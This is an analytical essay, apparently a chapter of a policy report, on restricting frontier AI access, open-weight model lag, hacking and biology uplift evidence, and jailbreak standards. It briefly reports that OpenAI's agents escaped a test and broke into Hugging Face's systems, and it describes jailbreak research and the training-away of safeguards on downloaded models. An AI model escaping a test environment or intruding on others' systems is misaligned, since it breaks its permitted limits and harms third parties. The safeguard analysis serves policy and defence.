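Miho Tanabe, an analyst at the Daiwa Institute of Research, anticipated much of this before Fable 5 came out. *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the General Public?* (Tanabe 2026), the English summary of a report she published in May, describes three scenarios that depend on how soon other developers match the frontier models and how strictly access is controlled.

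- In "the expansion of controlled-access AI", the leading closed models stay six months to a year ahead. Developers sell the public a version without some high-risk functions and reserve the full version for chosen organisations, which gives defenders time to prepare.
- In "the fragmentation of governance", several companies soon have closed models of similar ability, and each chooses its users by its own criteria. The two tiers survive, but nobody can keep track of everyone who has the strongest abilities.
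- In "the erosion of governance", an open-weight model reaches the same level within a short time. Companies can go on vetting applicants, but people they reject can simply download the alternative, and defenders get little or no head start.

In May, Tanabe thought that the world was in the first scenario, and the split between Fable and Mythos two weeks later closely matched her description of it. Whether the world leaves that scenario would depend most on how quickly competitors catch up. Tanabe's full report, *最先端 AI はなぜ一般提供されないのか*, cites Amodei's forecast that Chinese AI would match Mythos in 6 to 12 months. Only 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an American rival, GPT-5.6 Sol, was competitive with it on a test of exploiting software flaws.

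By that standard, the world began moving into the second scenario in June. The companies' rules do differ in the way Tanabe expected. An independent security researcher can apply for access to Mythos 5.2 but normally can't apply for fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra.

A government can push in the other direction by making all companies follow the same rules. US officials reportedly did something like this in late June, when they approved the partners for both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. Tanabe had warned that governments might restrict models for security reasons, but treated this as a possibility outside the three scenarios. Government restrictions turned out to matter about as much as competition did. A shared standard for vetting users could also bring the second scenario closer to the first, without officials having to approve each customer.

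Developers have reasons of their own to keep some control. Tanabe lists protection from copying, a lower risk of scandal or stricter regulation, and easier service to customers when chips are short. These benefits explain why a company might keep two tiers even after a rival has caught up. They would be worth much less if a free model had the same abilities, so the third scenario depends mainly on open-weight developers.

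Control could also return after it erodes. An open-weight model that matched Mythos Preview would end control over that level of ability, but a developer with a much stronger model could again start by limiting access to a small group of partners. The third scenario could then apply to last year's abilities and the first to this year's. Defenders would get a new head start with each big jump in ability, and its length would depend on how quickly open-weight developers caught up.

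## Whether open-weight models keep strong AI available to everyone

Anyone can download an open-weight model that does most of what the best closed models could do several months earlier. The largest of these models need a server with about eight specialised chips, so most people rent access from a company that hosts one. In 2026, open-weight models took between two and ten months to match the best closed ones, depending on the model and the test. For hacking, they took about four to seven months.

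Both forecasts in the previous sections depend on this lag, because a company's decision to deny someone access matters less when the lag is shorter.

### How researchers measure the lag

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score for each model. For each day in that period, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Because the scores are noisy, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher at least 5% of the time. The average lag would have been six months if Epoch had required the open model's score to be higher outright. Epoch's earlier estimate,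 for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, measures how far open models lag behind proprietary ones only on the day a developer publishes a model's weights. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that most open models were two to six months behind by his method. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did best, matching the score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. It was still the top open-weight model on 3 December, but by then Fable 5.1's score was 93 days old. The lag is shortest on the day an open model is released, so release-day figures understate it for most days.

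The number of months by which open-weight models lag behind closed ones doesn't show how much better the newest closed model is. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reported that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on a widely used index. That matched GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older, but the closed model Fable 5 scored 60.

All these methods also measure only how old the abilities of today's open models are. A government deciding whether to restrict a new model would want to know when open models will match it. Nobody can measure this until they do, and catching up could take longer than usual if the new model is a big improvement on earlier ones.

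### Why benchmarks may flatter open models

Developers can train a model on the questions in a public test, deliberately or by failing to filter them out of the training data. They can't easily do this with a private test. *How far behind are open models* compares open and closed models on nine public and eight private tests. For each score on each test, it measures the time between the first closed model to reach that score and the first open one. The lag was 4 to 6 months on the public tests and 8 to 10 months on the private ones.

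CAISI, the US government's testing unit, found a similar pattern in a single model, GLM-5.2. Z.ai had described the model's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81% on a public test of fixing software problems. On a private test of rewriting a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. GLM-5.2 also did significantly worse on the private test than Opus 4.6, which is older than both models Z.ai had named. Overall, CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with a closed model from six months before. CAISI (2026) had placed another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind.

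Tests that resemble paid work also favour closed models. The research firm SemiAnalysis gave models tasks from fields such as finance and law, and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of them. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash completed 5.4% and GLM-5.3 2.7%, according to CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026). Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues more generally that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open models with similar scores.

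Search and code tools can hide the difference between models. Without tools, Opus 5 scored 56.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 36.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of academic knowledge. OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* reports that when both models could search and run code, DeepSeek was slightly ahead, 63.9 to 63.6. Someone who uses a model mainly to look things up might not notice much of a lag.

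Other errors make open models look further behind than they are. People who run private tests often use outside companies to host the Chinese models so that the questions stay secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Closed developers have also had some access to a few of the supposedly private tests. Even so, four months is probably too short an estimate of the lag on unfamiliar work, and eight is safer. The measurements may improve. According to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, the company behind the index that yaroslavvb used has rebuilt it so that developers can't train on most of the test.

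### Kimi K3 and its successor

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 17 July, a month after Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and that Moonshot called it the largest open-weight model in the world. The company published the weights ten days after the announcement. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third overall, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind.

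David Sacks immediately used the launch to argue against restricting American models. He called it "concerning" and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race", according to a CNBC story carried in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). He thought other countries would not follow American rules if the United States slowed itself down.

Within three days, Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the model's weights let other companies meet some of the demand with their own chips. A developer short of chips therefore has a practical reason to publish, though Anthropic responded to its own shortage by limiting usage.

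Moonshot also offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service first, from 23 October, and published the weights on 4 November. The French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model at about the same time, so not all large open models come from China.

### Hacking and biology

Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than its general scores suggested. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested it together in July. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into attacks, K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%. The American models gained full control in an average of 20 of 41 cases, and K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber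 Capabilities* (2026) also reports that K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason for the uneven results. If Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, as US officials allege, it would have collected plenty of ordinary code but few exploits, because Anthropic's filters block requests for exploits. In that case, the filters slow down copying as well as misuse.

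Other results suggest that the lag in hacking is getting shorter. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of 4 to 7 months for recent models, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it, but on longer simulated attacks it matched only a model released almost seven months before it. AISI warned that these results did not show whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found that K3 solved some long tasks on a test where every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025.

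Z.ai then made its own jump in hacking ability with GLM-5.3. On 14 August it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4 to 54.4.

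CAISI had given Mythos Preview 57.2 on that test. Z.ai's set-up probably produces slightly higher scores, since GLM-5.2 also scored higher there than in CAISI's evaluation. Still, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an open-weight model seems to have come close to it on one important test. On a broader set of cyber tests, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

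There is much less evidence about biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, but it did not test whether the answers were right. Tencent reported that its Hy4 model scored 30.4 out of 100 on designing experiments, well below the leading models, and found no sign that the model makes biological harm significantly easier, but this assessment covers only one model and comes from its developer. AISI cautions against applying its cyber results to other abilities, so the lag in biology is best treated as unknown.

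### Why the leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how smaller developers can keep matching the leaders' older models while staying behind their newest ones. Chips provide more computing power per dollar each year, and better algorithms need less of it to reach the same performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021.

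As training a model with a given ability gets cheaper, more developers can afford to do it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which each developer's budget buys a better model than before, letting the developers with the largest budgets move ahead again.

Suppose that one developer spends $1 billion on training and another spends $100 million, and that the cost of any given ability then falls by 90%. The smaller developer can now build what the larger one had at the start. But the larger developer's $1 billion now buys a model that would previously have cost $10 billion. (These numbers are invented.)

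Epoch's data include a real case that looks similar. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index in January 2026, close to the 150 of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computing power used for GPT-5, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. By April, OpenAI had reached 158 with GPT-5.5.

Pilz and colleagues assume for simplicity that developers can use only the models they train themselves. Open weights remove that limit. Once one developer trains a model with some ability and publishes its weights, nobody else has to pay for the training. The ability can then spread from a few large companies to the public in one step, much sooner than falling costs alone would allow.

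The leaders' advantage also matters less on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Software could recognise handwritten digits almost perfectly by the early 2000s, so a better model adds practically nothing. If a model ever becomes good enough to break into any ordinary company's network, open models will eventually reach that level too, and attackers won't need a stronger model to do the same.

The company may still be safe if its defenders have a better model than the attackers. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their stronger models and greater inference compute to detect and stop attacks that use weaker ones. They are less hopeful where attack is inherently easier than defence. A very capable protein model, for example, might not find a cure for a toxin someone designed with a slightly worse one, so a permanent lead is more reassuring in cybersecurity than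 in biology.

### How much time a restriction can buy

A calculation that does not come from any of these works shows how the lag limits a restriction. Suppose the developer offers an ability to everyone R months after defenders first get it, and an open-weight model has it L months after defenders do. The restriction then gives defenders a head start of at most R or L months, whichever is smaller.

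The table applies this to two abilities of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to its partners on 7 April. From September, the public version of Anthropic's top model could look for software flaws, but in early December it still could not write exploits. The table sets L to the middle of Epoch's estimate for hacking.

| Ability | R | L | Longest possible head start | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
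| Finding software flaws | 5 months | 6.5 months | 5 months | Anthropic's own release |
| Writing exploits | 8 months so far | 6.5 months | 6.5 months | An open-weight model |

Waiting longer could have gained Anthropic another month and a half for flaw-finding, but for exploits, waiting stopped helping in about late October. After that, the block would still inconvenience honest security testers, but a criminal could download a model that did the same thing.

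The result for exploits depends heavily on L, the time open models take to catch up. If GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview in August, the head start was less than five months. If Mythos Preview was such a big jump that open models need ten months to match it, the block will preserve the head start until February.

The calculation also leaves out several things that could change the answer.

- R and L are not independent. Competitors can't copy the answers of a model they can't use, so a longer restriction may also lengthen the lag.
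- Other closed models can end the head start sooner, as GPT-5.6 Sol may have done in July, though an attacker would have had to get past its safeguards.
- Abilities arrive gradually. Kimi K3 was far behind the frontier in July, yet it could occasionally take over a small, poorly defended network.
- Defenders may not install their fixes before the head start ends.

Fixing a flaw can itself create a risk, because open-source projects such as Firefox publish their fixes before most users receive the update, and a fix shows where the flaw is. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. As open models improve, defenders need to deliver fixes faster as well as find flaws first.

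Open models can also help defenders. In July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

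### Who can afford to run the largest models

The file for Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 1.56 terabytes, larger than the hard drives of many personal computers. CafeF reports that running the model takes a server with around eight specialised Nvidia chips. A university or a medium-sized company could plausibly buy or rent such a server, but hardly anyone could run the model at home.

Most users will therefore depend on a host. Willison (2026) noted that seven companies were already offering Kimi K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter when its weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Fable 5 cost more than three times as much. A host can see and refuse requests just as Anthropic can, but a customer it refuses can try several others.

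Low prices help attackers too. In AISI's tests, one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek did not get as far.

Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. Someone running a model on a gaming computer may therefore face a lag closer to a year than to four months.

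Chinese state media present open weights as a way to share AI with poorer countries. According to Xinhua, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over a year, more than any other country's. But a country with few data centres will still have to rent computing power, often from abroad, and its access then depends on the supplier. Chinese hardware may give such countries more suppliers to choose from, since Huawei said its chips could run Kimi K3.1 Pro from the day of its release.

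### Whether open models will close too

The White House does not seem to plan to delay open-weight models. Three people familiar with its framework for testing AI told Dahlkamp and colleagues that it would cover the top products of American developers like OpenAI and Anthropic but exempt open-weight models, and The Next Web also reported the exemption. The exemption is understandable while open models are behind, and a voluntary American scheme could hardly make Moonshot wait. But if these reports are right, an American company could avoid the review by publishing its weights, which is the only kind of release nobody can reverse.

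In November, the Republican chairs of two House committees called the spread of Chinese models through American business a security risk, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. Their proposals would limit which models a defence contractor could use, for example, but other people could still download them.

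Beijing has more power over the supply, because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. According to AsiaOne, its draft export controls from October would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Official enthusiasm continued into late November, when *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), in People's Daily, celebrated the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro. But even a simplified licence could let officials delay a model that worried them.

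The developers have started to add conditions themselves. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai delayed publishing the model's weights for two weeks and first gave the model to vetted security partners for testing, which was a small version of defender-first access. The licence lets people run, modify and build on the model. But according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a company must pass a security review before selling access to the model if its group has revenue above $10 billion over any 12 months, and Z.ai decides the scope of that review. Tunguz, an investor, reports the same threshold and adds that Z.ai released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, under a standard licence without this condition.

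Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 affects many more hosts. Companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement once their group's revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. Neither licence stops a researcher from downloading a model, but both give the developers some control over the large hosts that people without their own servers depend on.

Alibaba may be moving further away from open weights. In August it promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a first for its top series. Three months later it launched a subscription-only preview of Qwen4-Max without announcing a plan to publish the weights, OhmyNews reports. Alibaba could still publish them later, but companies have less reason to release a model's weights when the model is good enough to sell.

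A shortage of money could have the same effect. Interconnects predicted in mid-2026 that Chinese open-weight developers would be the first to have trouble raising funds, possibly before the end of the year, and that the effects would be visible in their models three to nine months later. American companies might fill part of the gap. Nvidia, which sells more chips when more organisations run their own models, has committed $26 billion over five years to open-weight AI, according to Tunguz. So far, though, the open models closest to the frontier have not been American. By Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier at release, almost three times as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

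## Which restrictions the evidence of danger supports

Holding a model back for a few months helps only if people would otherwise have used it to cause harm in that time. Anthropic diverts most biology research away from its best public model, and in June a government order over one reported jailbreak took an earlier version offline. To judge decisions like these, outsiders need to know which harm the restriction is meant to prevent and how much the model adds to the tools people already have. They also need a test of the safeguards and a date for reviewing the evidence again.

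OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives priority to a danger if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Net new" is the awkward criterion because it depends on what the model is compared with. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded to work on such problems, left the choice of baseline open in its report *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

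Suppose that novices can do 5% of some dangerous task with a search engine, 15% with the best open-weight model and 17% with a new model. (These numbers are invented.) The new model adds only 2 points to what anyone can already download, so withholding it would help little. But novices using it score 12 points higher than with search, which is the total danger AI has added. A regulator who checked only that each release added less than 5 points to the best open-weight model could approve ten models in a row, each 2 points better than the last, and novices would go from 15% to 35%.

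### What models add in biology

Models have outscored human experts on written tests for some time. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. Three dozen leading experts answered parts of it and averaged 22%, while the latest models scored 55–61%, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

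Models that anyone can download now do about as well. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the company's first open-weight model, reports how 13 open models did on 107 text-only questions from a newer version of the test. GLM-5.2 came first with 56.4%, Beam scored 52% and Kimi K3 scored 50.5%, compared with 21.1% for experts. All 13 also beat the experts on a separate test about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. The two sets of virology scores aren't strictly comparable, because the full test includes questions with images. Still, people can now get this sort of knowledge from open models even if a developer withholds it from its own customers.

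A model's ability to answer a question is different from its ability to help a person use the answer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on biology tasks done on a computer. It reports that AI made them 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times, which is still a large effect. But on one test, which asked for long answers about virology, the novices with AI did no better than those without it.

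The best evidence about physical laboratory work comes from a randomised trial run in the summer of 2025 by Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no teacher. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters.

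Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Because so few people finished, the 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. There were some signs that AI helped. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, against 55% of the others, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Active Site concludes that there was probably no large effect, which seems right for the models of mid-2025.

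Whether this holds for today's models depends on why people failed. If they lacked manual skill, a better chatbot might not have helped much. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) used participants' notebooks and chats to find out what went wrong in one task, joining pieces of DNA. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate for the lab work itself could have been as high as 41%. Models had often given the others bad advice, and 2026 models no longer make the same mistakes.

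I am therefore wary of anyone who cites this trial as proof that AI can't help an amateur make a virus. It was good evidence when Active Site collected it, but it has been going out of date since. A restriction needs a review date because the evidence for imposing or lifting it can also go out of date.

Novices may also not be the main concern. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they ask better questions and can tell when an answer is wrong. Active Site's volunteers were mostly undergraduates, and half of them studied biological subjects, but few had much practical experience.

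### A trial that set its limits in advance

Amazon has come closest to showing what a well-grounded restriction looks like. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used a search engine and others used a model that Amazon had not yet released. One group used both, writing a plan without the model on the first day and revising it with the model on the second. Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

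The researchers had decided beforehand to count the model's help as "material" if it improved the plans by at least 10% of the scale on at least one measure of quality. The improvement had to be statistically significant and had to hold both for people who used the model from the start and for people who used it to revise a plan.

Only the radiological plans passed this test. Of the four areas, biology showed the smallest effect. Amazon responded by training the model not to give the specific kinds of help it had given and by updating its filters. A biologist or chemist using the model would have had no reason to notice these changes. When Amazon repeated the evaluation, the model no longer crossed the limits.

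The rule makes it fairly hard for a model to fail. In chemistry, the model helped people revise the practical side of their plans but not the science, and this help didn't count as material. The model is no good at starting a plan, but that might matter very little to someone who already has half of one. The experts also judged the plans on paper, because nobody could ethically carry them out.

The biology evidence supports blocking particular kinds of dangerous help in new models, mainly as a precaution. It gives much less support to diverting most biology questions, because open-weight models can answer many of them and Active Site's trial did not show that AI makes amateurs more likely to finish the laboratory work. The best argument for the broader restriction is that a mistake could kill a great many people and nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial of the strongest 2026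 models, which is a reason to run one soon.

### What models add in hacking

Hacking is easier to test, because a researcher can point a model at a copy of real software and see whether it breaks in. British and American government tests of Kimi K3 in July showed that the leading American models were much better than K3 at turning known flaws into attacks. That was good evidence for restricting the American models' ability to write exploits, at least until GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap in August.

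There is also evidence of real misuse. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. The tests don't measure how much damage would follow. Breaking into an undefended network in a simulation doesn't show that a model could help shut down a hospital, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that setting limits for this kind of danger can be difficult. The main uncertainty in hacking is how much harm could result, whereas in biology the possible harm is clear and the model's contribution is uncertain.

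When Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July, it published a list of what the model's cybersecurity filters should block. The list is based on three different ideas.

- Anthropic prohibits some requests, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power supply, because they help attackers far more than defenders.
- It blocks penetration testing and writing exploits because the same request can come from a professional or a criminal. It said it expected to do this until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors".
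- It blocks the search for software flaws only where other widely available models couldn't find them.

Under the third idea, Anthropic sets the filter by comparison with other tools and commits to loosening it as competitors improve. In September the company did let the public version look for flaws. The second idea points towards vetting people, which Anthropic's verification programme now does. Neither idea gives much support for keeping a whole model from the public.

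### Controlling the physical steps first

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs DNA, equipment and materials as well as advice, and they usually have to get these supplies from somebody else. A company that makes DNA to order can check each order and who placed it. This check works equally well whether the customer got their instructions from Claude, a downloaded model or a textbook, so it doesn't depend on how good a developer's filters are or how soon open models catch up. It also doesn't limit what a vaccine researcher can ask a model.

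This is a good reason to start with checks on the physical steps and to restrict models only where those checks leave a gap. Defenders would still get new models first. Restrictions on everyone else would be stricter where the danger is better demonstrated and where a mistake would be harder to undo. Broad access also has a safety benefit. If a company uses a model internally for months while the public sees only weaker ones, society gets less warning of what is coming.

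Britain is already trying the defenders' part of this in biology. It has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million committed by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Google DeepMind also plans to give the lab trusted access to its models. The same article reports that the research organisation RAND warns no single safeguard will be enough. RAND wants access restricted and materials screened, backed by ways to detect and respond to misuse.

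RAND's caution is sensible, because AI could weaken the physical checks too. Reflection AI tested open models on evading screening as part of its work on Beam. If a model is good at evading screening, the DNA company's checks are no longer independent of the model's safeguards, because someone who gets past the safeguards could use the model to get past the checks.

The hardest problem for this approach is that people may someday be able to make a weapon without taking any step that others can see. If they could make it cheaply and quickly from ordinary supplies, suppliers would have no suspicious order to refuse. Governments might then feel they had to watch everybody or keep the models closed permanently. Even when an order does look suspicious, noticing it helps only if somebody can act before the attack.

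I think this worry is mostly premature for the biological threats of the next few years. Making a biological weapon still seems to take special materials and weeks of work. Active Site gave its volunteers a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and over 90% of them still failed. It would be a mistake to close today's models because of a weapon that may exist decades from now. But if tests began to show that amateurs could make a weapon without the visible steps, the case for much tighter control of models would become strong.

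Hacking has no physical step. An attacker needs only a computer and perhaps some rented servers, and can strike within hours. Fixing a flaw before anyone uses it is the closest equivalent to screening DNA orders, so early access for defenders matters more here than in biology. People can usually restore a hacked system, but some attacks could do permanent harm, such as killing patients by cutting a hospital's power.

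### A higher bar for weights than for servers

"Releasing" a model can mean letting customers use it on the developer's servers, letting other companies build products on it, or letting anyone download it. The developer's ability to correct a mistake is different in each case, so the evidence it needs before release should be different too.

| Kind of release | What the developer can do if it was wrong | What to test first |
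|---|---|---|
| Use on the developer's own servers | Block requests, close accounts, improve the filters or withdraw the model | The model with its safeguards on |
| Products built by other companies | Cut off the company, though it may not know who the company's users are | The finished product, including the tools it gives the model |
| Downloadable weights | Stop distributing the file, which leaves existing copies working | The model after someone has removed its safeguards and trained it further |

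The middle row is easy to overlook. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that software that lets a model plan and use other tools can make it more capable, and can even produce help that the model alone would not have given. A developer that has tested only the model therefore doesn't fully know what its business customers' products can do.

A rough calculation shows how much stronger the evidence of safety should be for publishing a model's weights than for hosting the model. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model does one unit of harm for every month that attackers can use it. If the developer hosts the model and fixes the problem after a month, the expected harm is 0.05 units. If it publishes the weights, and defences take 24 months to catch up, the expected harm is 1.2 units. To reduce that to 0.05, the developer would have to be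 confident that the chance of danger was only about 0.2%. Waiting for signs of misuse is therefore a reasonable plan only if the developer hosts the model.

This calculation should count only the harm that the release adds. If an equally capable model is already available to download, one more makes little difference. Reflection AI relied on this argument when it published Beam. It rated the model's effect as "Limited" in biology, chemistry, hacking and loss of control, meaning that Beam didn't materially expand the threats compared with similar open models.

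Beam scored 61% on the test about human pathogens, the highest of the 13 models but only 0.3 points above GLM-5.2. This supports the argument that releasing Beam adds little danger beyond that of existing models. But if the same argument were used to justify ten releases in a row, the small increases in danger could add up to a large one. Reflection AI reports that Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests in the company's own tests, but people who download the model can train those refusals away. Filters aimed at individual dangers might have kept hazardous knowledge out of the model, but Reflection AI left them for future training runs.

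Toh and Jain would settle these questions by sorting models into three tiers. Anyone could use models for learning, even anonymously, and download them. Models for "exploration", meaning research and development, would require more identification as they became more capable. Frontier models would be available only to vetted organisations for approved purposes, and never as open weights. Independent bodies such as national AI safety institutes would rate each model on four criteria: its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record. The strictest rating would decide the tier, so a model that was harmless on three criteria could still be placed in the top tier because of the fourth.

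They are most convincing on model weights. They argue that a safety test of the original model reveals little about the thousands of altered versions that follow, and they want developers to show that safeguards survive attempts to train them away.

For hosted models, though, the scheme is much stricter than the evidence requires. Fable 5.2 is at the frontier, so the law firms and programmers who use it today would have to become vetted organisations or lose access, even though Anthropic can block dangerous requests and allow the rest. An agent could also move into the top tier because it works for long periods without supervision. The scheme also assigns tiers without regard to what rivals already offer. GLM-5.3 might well qualify as a frontier model, but anybody can download it. Toh and Jain accept that some developers will publish their models anyway and that their scheme would concentrate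 capability in fewer hands.

### Why some jailbreaks have to be acceptable

No developer could meet a requirement that its model never be jailbroken, though such a rule would let a government avoid weighing this evidence. Anthropic expects people to keep finding jailbreaks of its models, and the independent tests give no reason for more optimism.

In July, the non-profit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models to look for universal jailbreaks. It counted a method as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it found 448 for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. It found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200.

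A rule that treated one jailbreak as failure would ignore this large difference. AI Frontiers reports that researchers have since found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol as well, so the rule would rate Sol and Grok as equally unsafe, although Sol took far more effort to break. Safeguards can also weaken during use. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported in December that protections against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure in tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety testing company.

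Trying to block every dangerous request also hurts honest users, because the only way to be sure of success is to block nearly everything that resembles one. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a small error doesn't let a dangerous one through. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A standard that every model fails also lets officials withdraw whichever model they like. A more useful rule would specify how much effort a safeguard must withstand and how quickly the developer must respond when it fails. FAR.AI has made a first attempt at the effort requirement, publishing a minimum standard made up of publicly known attacks that other developers have already learned to stop.

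### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

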